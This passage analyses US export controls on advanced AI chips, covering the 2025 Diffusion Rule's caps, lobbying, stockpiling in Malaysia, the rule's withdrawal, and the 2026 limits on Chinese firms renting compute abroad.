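These figures match the chip counts that the White House (2025) gave when it announced the rule, with two exceptions. The White House said an approved national operator could buy 320,000 chips "over the next two years", but the rule's schedule allows about 270,000 by the end of 2026 and reaches 320,000 only in 2027. It also said 7 per cent of an allied operator's computing power was likely to be hundreds of thousands of chips, but for that share to be even 200,000, the operator would need nearly 2.9 million H100s or their equivalent, more than any company was thought to own at the time.

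Because BIS counted computing power instead of the number of chips, newer chips would have used up a cap faster. Nvidia's B200 rates about 36,000 TPP, so the country allocation would have covered only about 22,000 of them. Once a country reached its allocation, officials would have refused further applications. Small orders and chips for approved operators would not have counted towards the allocation.

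The caps limited the number of chips in any one country more than total US sales. The allocations for 150 countries added up to about 7.5 million H100s. Most middle-tier countries would not have needed 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, so the cap mattered mainly to the dozen or so with large data-centre plans. Even there, approved operators would have needed permission from BIS to train the largest closed models on their chips.

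A company also could not escape the caps just by building in an exempt country, because the allied exemption depended on the location of both its headquarters and its chips. An Indian company with a data centre in Germany did not qualify.

Buyers in the middle tier had a clear reason to take delivery early. BIS would have counted the chips "licensed to each destination" from 2025 onwards, but before 15 May exporters needed no licence for many middle-tier countries, including Malaysia and India. A chip that reached Malaysia in March would therefore not have used up any of the Malaysian allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* instead stated that exports would count from 1 January 2025, which would have included that chip. The same page added that the published rule prevails wherever the two differ, so a careful lawyer would have told a buyer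 that early chips would not count against the allocation.

The exemption for goods in transit was narrower than law firms' summaries suggest. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) protected only goods that were already aboard a carrier on 15 May under an actual order, and only if they arrived by 16 June. Operators from allied countries had another reason to hurry. They had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new site, so even a company that gave notice the day the rule was released could not have shipped under that provision until 12 July.

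### Lobbying and expectations of repeal

Oracle objected before the rule was public. In December 2024 its executive vice-president, Ken Glueck, ranked the proposal below the Clipper Chip, a failed 1990s plan to give the US government access to encrypted calls, in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024). On 5 January he claimed that the draft would shrink the world chip market for American firms by 80 per cent (Glueck, 2025). If he meant sales, that can't be right for Nvidia, which made 47 per cent of its revenue in the United States that year. Oracle had a lot to lose, having promised more than $6.5 billion for cloud facilities in Malaysia three months earlier.

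Glueck also complained that firms would have only 60 days to comply. The rule that BIS released eight days later gave them 120. BIS said this was to let firms study the rule and comment on it, and the timing alone doesn't show that Oracle's complaint made the difference. Comments were due on 15 May, which was also the compliance date. BIS (2025) lists 67 comments, few for a rule that affected most of the world, but the largest companies had other ways to be heard. Fortune (2025), citing the *New York Times*, reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied against the rule before its release.

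On the day of the release, Nvidia wrote that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests", although nobody had to comply for 120 days. No sales figures could have supported that claim yet, so it is best read as a prediction. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell the same day, but so did those of Palantir, a software company that exports no chips. Nvidia also used its statement, issued a week before the inauguration, to praise the first Trump administration and say it looked forward to a return to policies of that kind, openly hoping for repeal.

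Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of what it expected. Its annual report in February listed the rule among its principal risks, according to a summary by Game Industry Library, which puts Nvidia's supply obligations at $30.8 billion in late January. They were $29.8 billion at the end of April, according to Wealth Professional's *"Incredibly strong" demand powers Nvidia past US$44bn despite export curbs*. A supplier that expected to lose much of its market in 150 countries would have committed to buying less, but Nvidia's commitments barely changed, even though the H20 ban cancelled some of them in April. However, Nvidia was also short of chips for American customers, who could have bought whatever the capped countries could not.

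Microsoft waited until late February, when its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that customers in the middle tier "now worry" about whether they will get enough American AI technology, and warned that they would turn to China. Halligan (2025), in *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf*, reported the post as a plea for the Gulf states in particular. Smith wanted the new administration to remove the caps but keep the security standards. Those standards would have cost Microsoft less than they cost smaller rivals, since it already ran data centres for the US government.

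Morrison Foerster expected restrictions to increase whether the Trump administration implemented the rule as written or changed it before May. On 30 January Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to start preparing, because the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. In late April Reuters reported that officials were considering replacing the tiers with agreements between governments, and cutting the exemption for small orders from about 1,700 chips to 500. The advice was therefore sound even for a firm that expected Trump to repeal the rule, because its own orders could still face a tighter limit.

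### Data-centre plans in capped countries

Companies kept announcing new projects in the middle tier after January, though these should have become rarer if the caps had deterred builders. Smith announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, a middle-tier country, in Warsaw the week before his post. This is weak evidence that Microsoft discounted the rule, because the rule would have allowed the project. Even if Microsoft had spent the whole sum on chips at $50,000 each, it would have bought only 14,000, and it was a natural candidate for approved status.

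India's plans varied more in size. In January Amazon's cloud business promised $8.3 billion for Maharashtra. Later that month the Indian government selected companies to supply researchers and start-ups with about 18,700 GPUs, most of them H100s. If all the chips had needed a licence, they would have used over a third of India's allocation through 2027. Ten days after BIS released the rule, Bloomberg reported that the conglomerate Reliance was planning a three-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the 320,000 chips that an approved operator could eventually install would draw less than half a gigawatt. Reliance could not have filled a site of that size with American chips under the rule. Either it did not expect the caps to last, or this was an early plan and it had not yet committed to the full size.

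Reuters reported in April that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was considering a large data centre in Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil. Brazil's cap can't have been ByteDance's main concern, because the older licence requirement for Chinese companies applied to it in every country.

Malaysia's largest projects came before the rule. Microsoft, Google and Oracle together promised more than $10 billion there in 2024, mostly for cloud and AI facilities. They could not easily have undone plans of that size in four months, and these commitments would have brought chips into the country in 2025 with or without a deadline.

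In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had halted or delayed projects in Indonesia, Britain, Australia and several American states. Only Indonesia was in the middle tier, so the caps cannot explain the pattern. Microsoft probably pulled back because its own forecasts had changed.

The Gulf states responded by negotiating. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, visited Washington in March, and the White House then announced that the United Arab Emirates would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Emirates wanted easier access to chips, but their interest in a deal predated the Diffusion Rule because exporters had needed licences to send them advanced chips since 2023.

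### Chip shipments to Malaysia

Imports are stronger evidence than announcements, and Malaysia's drew the most attention. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relayed figures that an X user had taken from Taiwanese government data. They show $6.45 billion of GPU imports from January to April 2025, against $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Even at $50,000 a chip, the 2025 imports would amount to 129,000 chips, well over twice Malaysia's three-year allocation. Chips imported by approved operators would not have counted towards that allocation, but the cap would clearly have been tight for Malaysia.

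Tom's Hardware linked the buying to the approach of 15 May. Malaysia's imports were already growing fast, so to judge how much of the buying was unusual, we need to estimate what the country would have imported anyway. *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, a forum post by Nenni, gives a total of $1.28 billion for 2023. This implies that imports were 3.8 times as large in 2024, which is growth of about 12 per cent a month. The table continues that trend into 2025 and compares it with the monthly figures from ITC.ua and TrendForce.

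| 2025 | Imports ($bn) | If 2024's growth had continued ($bn) | Difference ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.12 | 0.78 | +0.34 |
| February | 0.63 | 0.87 | −0.24 |
| March | 1.96 | 0.98 | +0.98 |
| April | 2.74 | 1.09 | +1.65 |
| Total | 6.45 | 3.72 | +2.73 |

Imports were 73 per cent above trend, and almost all of the excess came in March and April. We would expect this timing from pull-forward, because the importers in Alessandria and colleagues' tariff model also wait until the last two or three months before a deadline to build up stock.

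A second benchmark is Nvidia's growth in the rest of the world, where most of its sales went to American and other exempt buyers. Morningstar's *Nvidia Earnings* puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to late April 2025 at $39.1 billion, 36 per cent more than its average quarter in the previous financial year. Malaysia's imports from February to April were 4.4 times their 2024 average. If they had grown only as fast as Nvidia's data-centre revenue, they would have been about $3.7 billion lower. Worldwide demand for AI chips therefore explains only a small part of the Malaysian rise.

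This comparison also explains why Nvidia's total sales showed no rush. Its revenue grew by 12 per cent in that quarter, the same rate as in the quarter before. An extra $3.7 billion would be less than a tenth of its data-centre revenue, and Nvidia could have met that demand by making other customers wait. Its sales by country wouldn't reliably reveal a rush either. Nvidia attributed a fifth of its revenue that quarter to Singapore, another middle-tier country, but told investors that large customers use Singapore for invoicing and that it almost always ships the products elsewhere.

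There is an excess on either benchmark, but the deadline is only one possible cause. Nvidia was also switching to its new Blackwell generation of chips, which already provided almost 70 per cent of its data-centre revenue that quarter. Operators in Malaysia who had postponed orders in 2024 to get the newer chips would have received them in the same months, and at higher prices. Comparing Malaysia with Nvidia's worldwide sales removes this effect only if Malaysian buyers were no keener on Blackwell than buyers elsewhere.

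American tariffs could also have played a part. On 2 April President Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries, then on 9 April paused most of them for 90 days, and exporters rushed to ship goods during the pause. Companies such as Wiwynn and Supermicro assemble servers in Malaysia, some of them for export, so some of the chips that Taiwan shipped there in April may have left again inside servers for American customers, who were exempt from the caps.

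Chinese demand is the confound that bothers me most, since it would have raised imports into Malaysia more than into most countries. ByteDance and other Chinese companies were legally renting computing power there, and had more reason to as a ban on the H20 looked more likely. Smugglers may have added to the demand. In February Singapore charged three men over servers that had gone on to Malaysia, and Lim (2025), in *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*, described the Malaysian government tracking shipments under American pressure. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gave stockpiling for local cloud companies and rerouting to China as explanations. Ali (2025), in *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*, pointed out that no public data show where the chips ended up.

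The 3,400 per cent in those headlines compares March 2025 with March 2023, when Malaysia bought very little. Tom's Hardware earlier reported a more useful figure, a 366 per cent rise from March 2024 in Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia. The value of those exports is uncertain, since Tom's Hardware gives $1.87 billion for March and TrendForce gives $2.4 billion, which may be the April figure.

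The best test of stockpiling would be whether imports dipped in June and July, but the figures that circulated in May 2025 stop at April. Four months of Malaysian imports can't show whether stockpiling occurred without the same monthly data for exempt countries such as Japan and other capped countries such as India. The Malaysian data are consistent with anywhere from zero to about $3 billion in purchases moved earlier.

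### After the withdrawal

The largest deals in the capped countries came within days of the withdrawal. On 13 May, during Trump's visit to Riyadh, Nvidia agreed to supply the Saudi state-backed company Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Two days later the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. One year's imports could be ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year allocation, and each chip would be more powerful than an H100.

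The timing of Trump's trip is a simpler explanation for these deals than the rule having held back investment, and governments had been negotiating for months. The Commerce Department authorised sales to Humain and the Emirati company G42 only in November 2025, up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each. Exporters still needed licences for the Gulf under the 2023 controls, which were separate from the Diffusion Rule. Withdrawing the rule removed a future limit on quantity for the Gulf states but left in place the licence requirement that delayed their chips.

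Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the withdrawal on the company's results call in May and mentioned the site in the Emirates. But Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that a replacement rule might bring new restrictions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*. In early July Bloomberg reported that officials were drafting a rule for Malaysia and Thailand. Later that month Malaysia began to require permits, with 30 days' notice, for exports of high-performance American AI chips, as Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports. The Malaysian government was probably trying to avoid a new American cap, two months after Washington had dropped the previous one.

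### Distorted investment or a rule that firms ignored

One reading is that the rule did damage even though it never applied. Smith's worried customers and Nvidia's statement support this, and the Malaysian imports fit it. If customers thought their supply of American chips would run out in 2027, some would have chosen other suppliers or built elsewhere, and withdrawing the rule in May would not have brought all of them back. Brookings predicted in January that the rule would push middle-tier countries towards computing systems that did not depend on American technology.

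There is little evidence of lasting damage. Nvidia's statement, Smith's post and Glueck's post of 5 January do not name any cancelled orders or projects, though all three companies would have gained from naming one. Middle-tier countries also had no alternative supplier in 2025, because Chinese companies wanted most of the AI chips Huawei could make.

The other reading is that firms expected Trump to repeal the rule and carried on. Nvidia's steady supply commitments and Reliance's three gigawatts support this reading. Carvao (2025) was already describing the rule in the past tense by 6 May, a week before its withdrawal. However, lawyers were telling clients to prepare, and many of the projects that went ahead would have fitted under the caps, so they don't show that firms expected a repeal.

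I think both readings are partly right, because buying early costs little and a firm can do it even if it doubts the limit will be enforced. In the stockpiling example, a cutoff costs the buyer half the price of a chip and storage costs 4 per cent a month. Malaysia's excess of $2.7 billion is about two and a half months of imports at the April trend. A buyer who wanted that much stock would be acting as if the chance of enforcement were about 20 per cent. If only half the excess was stockpiling, that chance falls to 10 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, since the loss and the storage cost are round numbers, but they show that buyers could have stockpiled heavily even if they thought repeal very likely.

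The theory fits builders less well than buyers. At a 20 per cent chance of enforcement, the builder in the build-or-wait example should have waited, even with impatient rivals, but builders kept announcing projects. They may have put the chance lower than buyers did. They may also have relied on approved status, which would have given the largest of them far more room than the country caps. Records of construction starts by country would help to separate the two explanations, but only for projects too large for the rule to allow.

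### The draft of March 2026

The Commerce Department withdrew its second attempt at worldwide licensing about two weeks after it became public. The press described the draft in early March 2026. The department confirmed that it was working on new rules but denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, according to Tom's Hardware. The draft was in some ways stricter than the Diffusion Rule. Even close allies would have needed approval for large orders, and the biggest buyers would have faced an investment condition that the earlier rule did not include.

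Hardly anyone probably had time to buy ahead of it. A supplier that could ship at one and a half times its normal rate, as in the stockpiling example, would have delivered only one extra week's supply in two weeks. That increase would be too small to detect in monthly trade figures, which tripled in Malaysia between February and March the year before. Like Russia's importers in 2022, buyers also had no deadline to buy before.

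Companies could also have reacted within two weeks in ways that leave no public record, such as delaying a data-centre contract or calling officials. Nvidia, the main supplier, more than doubled its supply commitments between April and July 2026, so the draft did not make it noticeably more cautious about worldwide demand. However, AI demand was growing so fast that a small effect would not show.

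Firms could learn from the episode that a second administration, from the other party, also wanted to control large clusters in friendly countries. A builder that learned this would have left some room in its plans for a limit on who could use its chips. The remote-access rule imposed such a limit eight months later.

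## A current case: the 2026 limits on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips in 2026, but they could rent time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan. After the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, anyone who signed such a lease knew that Washington might stop it. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a limit by regulation instead, and gave data centres that already served Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The case therefore covers ten months when the limit was only a threat, four days between the rule's release and its start, and a grace period that is still running. Evidence from those ten months comes mostly from unnamed sources, while several companies have spoken on the record since the rule came out.

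### How much computing power China rents

Three groups have estimated the share of China's AI compute that companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, has its own model of China's total supply. Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm, gave The Straits Times a figure for *Jensen Huang is back*. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports an October forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

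| Estimate | What it counts | Rented share |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | All AI compute, older model | More than a third |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | All AI compute, new model | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Only compute usable for training the most advanced models | About a third |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | AI compute available to Chinese firms | About 30% |
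| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2027, without the new rule | About a third |

ChinaTalk's estimated share fell between April and November because the newsletter changed its model, so the drop doesn't show whether renting fell. In the new model, the rented chips equal roughly 1.2 million H100s. If that is a third of the compute in clusters big enough for advanced training, those clusters hold about 3.6 million H100 equivalents. If it is also a fifth of all China's compute, the total is about 6 million, and some 2.4 million would be in clusters too small for advanced training. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. Both parts of the fraction are uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly who rents which building, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

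There is better evidence that leading Chinese models depend on foreign chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers must have either rented or smuggled the chips, but the analysis can't show which.

The research group Epoch tracks large data centres. By ChinaTalk's count, about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Two companies, DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, could therefore decide what happens to most of the visible supply.

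### Ten months under a threat

The House vote didn't visibly slow the growth of renting. ChinaTalk counts about 0.7 million H100-equivalents added between January and October at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam that probably have Chinese tenants. That would be more than half of the rented total, though the two figures come from different counts. A data centre that opened in mid-2026 must have been under construction before the House voted, so the openings are weak evidence of how builders judged the bill. New approvals are slightly better evidence. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026).

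Tencent's behaviour is more informative because it made a large commitment late in the period. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, describes a five-year lease on about 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle's data centres in South-east Asia, worth about $7 billion, with some 30 per cent due at the start. The deal became public on 30 September. Tencent is unlikely to have agreed to pay about $2.1 billion in advance if it expected to lose access within a year, unless the contract protected its deposit. The price also showed no obvious premium for political risk. It was about $1.60 per chip per hour, a third less than SemiAnalysis' estimate for a one-year H100 contract, though longer leases are usually cheaper and nobody has said which chips Tencent would have got.

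Companies may also be paying in advance to secure computing power before any limits take effect. Tencent's capital spending rose by 176 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of such prepayments. But chip rental companies can demand deposits whenever chips are scarce, and chips were scarce in 2026 regardless of the bill in Congress.

Chinese companies also tried to buy chips for their own data centres outside China. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences covering 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure of 19 November that ChinaTalk describes. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute Chinese firms use abroad. BIS returned all the applications without action, which left renting as the main lawful route.

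American suppliers became more cautious in early November, while renting was still legal. On 3 November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to customers outside China. The requirement covered only future contracts, according to five people cited in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia's sales teams told clients about it without giving written notice, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

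Twelve days later, BIS said that exporters had needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. Nvidia's 51 per cent requirement would have kept its clients just under that line. Nvidia may have known how officials read the old rule, or it may have picked a majority because it was easy to explain. The requirement gave little protection against the new rule. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s could have leased 49,000 of them to Chinese customers on Nvidia's terms, about 65 times the number that now requires a licence.

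Oracle cancelled the Tencent lease at about the same time, after US officials told it of their concerns, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 November. This looks like over-compliance that was probably in Oracle's commercial interest. In a tight market it could find other tenants for 100,000 advanced chips, whereas a dispute with Washington could have hurt the rest of its business. However, Tencent may have been less attached to the deal than its size suggests, because officials from its home province, Guangdong, had visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *Oracle abandons US$7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump pressure, FT reports*. Oracle remained one of ByteDance's main suppliers of computing power in Asia, so, like Nvidia, it gave up future Chinese business but kept its existing business.

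Chinese buyers began to hurry only a few days before the rule came out. The scandal that cost Jensen Huang his post at Nvidia broke on 8 November and involved a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation. Four days later, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, cited three unnamed people who said Chinese companies feared the affair would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. One large cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in overseas capacity, others had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller developers were considering locking in capacity. The report doesn't mention any signed leases.

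On the same day, Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 7.1 per cent in Hong Kong, and those of the AI developers Z.AI and MiniMax each fell by at least 7 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The bill had already been waiting in the Senate for ten months, so the scandal seems to have changed investors' view of the risk far more than the House vote had.

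Reserving capacity would not have helped much, because the company renting out the chips must obey the new limit too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, later told investors that everyone would have less advanced compute, "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China". Computing time can't be stored, so the only way to use rented chips ahead of a ban is to run the training earlier. Chips already inside China can be stockpiled, and two of Reuters' sources said that grey-market traders had begun to do so.

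### What BIS published

The grace period covers only data centres that already had Chinese customers. Suppliers of new chips have had to comply since 19 November.

The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five of its GB200 racks, exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). Operators can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in data centres that work as a single pool, even if their only link is digital.

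Exporters have to find out who their customers' customers are by collecting each data centre's checks on its clients, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may also be necessary when the direct customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company. These duties make it harder to sell to any cloud company that is vague about its clients, even if all of those clients are lawful.

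The separate licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to any use. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight add that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except in deals between certain pre-approved firms. American cloud companies can therefore keep adding chips to their Malaysian data centres, but they need a licence to rent those chips to ByteDance above the threshold.

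The rule has two large gaps. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Virginia that it can't rent in Johor, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show someone. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much of the computing power in Johor might qualify. The definition of a recommender system excludes systems that generate new content, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a given chip is being used to rank videos or train a chatbot.

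BIS's claims about its earlier controls may affect companies' behaviour more than the new threshold does. According to Holland & Knight, BIS claims in the rule's introduction that the 2023 controls always covered exports to a data centre whose main remote user was Chinese, and advises companies that broke them to report themselves. Many companies had believed the opposite, and BIS itself had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity. Morrison Foerster call the claims about earlier data centres "contestable".

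If officials can later decide that a sale was already unlawful, a supplier takes a legal risk even by shipping before a limit takes effect, and a careful supplier will stop as soon as officials start to talk about a limit. BIS's reading of the old section also makes the grace period less valuable to the Johor operators. A data centre with one dominant Chinese tenant has 90 days to seek permission under the new section, but on that reading it may have been breaking the law since it opened.

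### Suppliers, lenders and Johor since the rule

Some of the sharpest reactions came from firms that had no grace period. The rule ended one way for chip factories and packaging companies to certify for themselves that a Chinese-designed chip needed no licence. Reuters reported in November that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards much older processes. ChinaTalk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that TSMC and Samsung paused shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. These pauses are mainly compliance, because the rule was already in force. The companies may have gone further than the law required with phone chips, most of which ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve eventually.

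At least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to South-east Asia, according to a Maybank analyst quoted in The Straits Times. Most buyers there without an American parent now need a licence, so we would expect suppliers to pause deliveries until the paperwork is clear. The suspensions would be over-compliance only if they also covered exempt American companies, and the analyst did not say whether they did.

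The lenders' response is better evidence of expectations, because the rule puts no duty on banks as such. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, The Straits Times reports. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times, describes bankers reconsidering finance for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that also planned to serve ByteDance. The two reports may concern the same loan. At $50,000 each, $480 million would buy 9,600 chips, far more than the rule allows without a licence.

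A rough example shows why a lender stops sooner than a tenant. Suppose the bank would earn 9 per cent of the loan over its life, but would lose 40 per cent if the data centre could not lawfully serve its one customer. Lending is profitable only if the chance of enforcement is below 9 ÷ 49, or about 18 per cent. If the borrower could quickly find another tenant, the loss might be only 10 per cent, and the loan would be profitable at any chance up to about 47 per cent. A data centre financed around ByteDance is closer to the first case. The bank also loses little by waiting three months to see what BIS does.

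Property investors in Johor have behaved similarly. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy there, told The Straits Times that money had "become more selective" but had not fled. His comment covers investors in general and gives no count of cancelled projects, so it is weak evidence that construction has fallen. As of early December, there were no reports of a Johor operator winning a licence or evicting a Chinese tenant.

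On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the rule and said that his ministry would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He later said that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers and was seeking clarification from Washington. Operators have not had to disclose their clients in the past, and confidentiality agreements bind most of them, an analyst says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A landlord that provides only the building and the power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. If it doesn't, it can't supply the information that exporters now need, so it may lose deliveries even if none of its tenants is Chinese.

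Washington then put Megaspeed and six related firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist on 24 November. Malaysia's investment agency had to tell operators not to host or serve any of the seven. This was enforcement under the older system of lists, prompted by suspected smuggling, and it doesn't show how BIS will treat an openly Chinese tenant that applies for a licence.

### What Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have done

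The big Chinese companies responded publicly within days. Lau said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Both had reason to prepare investors for bad news but no obvious reason to invent it. Alibaba had increased its capital spending by 60 per cent in the quarter to September, so lowering the target would be a clear change of direction.

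On 2 December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were also shifting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. The report, in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), relies on four unnamed people. Two said Tencent might move up to half of its planned spending on renting and buying Nvidia hardware, and most of it if access ended altogether. One source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027.

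Tencent's plan is unusual evidence because it depends explicitly on enforcement. The company would move up to half of the budget while the rule's effect is uncertain, and most of it if the rule proves effective. We can't treat the half as Tencent's estimate of the probability that it will be, because chip supply also limits how much the company can move. Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, and the same rule has made it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC or Samsung. All three companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington will enforce the rule before they settle the amounts.

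These companies lose less by waiting than a builder would, but waiting is still risky. Huawei's output for 2027 is limited, and a company that orders in March may find that its rivals have already reserved it. Each company therefore has a reason to shift some spending now, even if it thinks BIS will be lenient. ByteDance is spending more on chips of its own design and still buys from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Alibaba is putting more into T-Head, its in-house chip unit, and Tencent may do the same for Enflame, a chipmaker it backs.

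The rule isn't the only possible cause. Nvidia had said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China, which alone would have forced a change of budget. Beijing had also been pressing companies all year to buy Chinese chips. But Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and Tencent's to fall below its 2026 level. A company only obeying Beijing would replace foreign chips with Chinese ones. Lower total spending suggests the companies expect to go without some of the compute they had planned to rent.

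Start-ups reported trouble sooner than the rule seems to require. By late November Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI, another developer, warned that losing overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. The new section allowed the companies renting them chips to continue until February. If one of those companies cut Z.AI off in November, it either acted early out of caution or accepted BIS's view that the service was already unlawful. Z.AI may also have been running late for its own reasons, since ten days is a short time for a large project to fall behind.

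Industry insiders told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese firms were exploring renting from data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies without obvious ties to China. Renting in Europe would still fall under the rule, which covers data centres in any foreign country and applies based on a company's ultimate parent. Data centres in the United States are exempt for now, so firms renting there don't need to hide their ties to China to comply with this rule. The insiders doubted that anyone could find enough chips in one place to train a new model. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, but it must have planned that well before November, so this is evidence of a response to the earlier controls.

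### Will the Commerce Department enforce the rule?

ChinaTalk welcomes the rule but doubts that the department will apply it. BIS's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The department that must now process the licences may therefore not have wanted the policy. Critics also accuse the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, of stalling a crackdown on chip smuggling. ChinaTalk attributes Huang's return to Nvidia on 23 November to pressure from President Trump.

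Relations with Beijing give Washington another reason not to enforce the rule. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 17 November, days before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced it. The ministry tied its threat to enforcement, so Washington could avoid countermeasures by leaving the rule in place and granting licences freely. BIS had already suspended another rule, the Affiliates Rule, as part of a truce with China. The legal basis for the limits on renting chips abroad is also open to challenge. WilmerHale point out that BIS had itself argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access.

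The evidence on the other side is mostly what officials have done. BIS turned back the applications for 1.12 million H200s, blacklisted Megaspeed within nine days of releasing the rule, and interpreted the 2023 controls in a way that would let it punish past conduct. Members of Congress from both parties want strict controls. If the AI Overwatch Act stays in the defence package, it would put a ban on remote access to the most advanced chips into law, and a court defeat for BIS would then matter less.

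Much of the enforcement may also be hidden from the public. The rule lets BIS tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for a particular customer or country. BIS decides applications case by case, without published criteria, and expects about a hundred more of them a year. Outsiders may be unable to tell for months whether the policy is lenient or strict. ChinaTalk reports that BIS has become much slower at processing licences, so an operator that applies in December could still have no decision by the 17 February deadline. It would then have to choose between stopping the service and continuing without permission.

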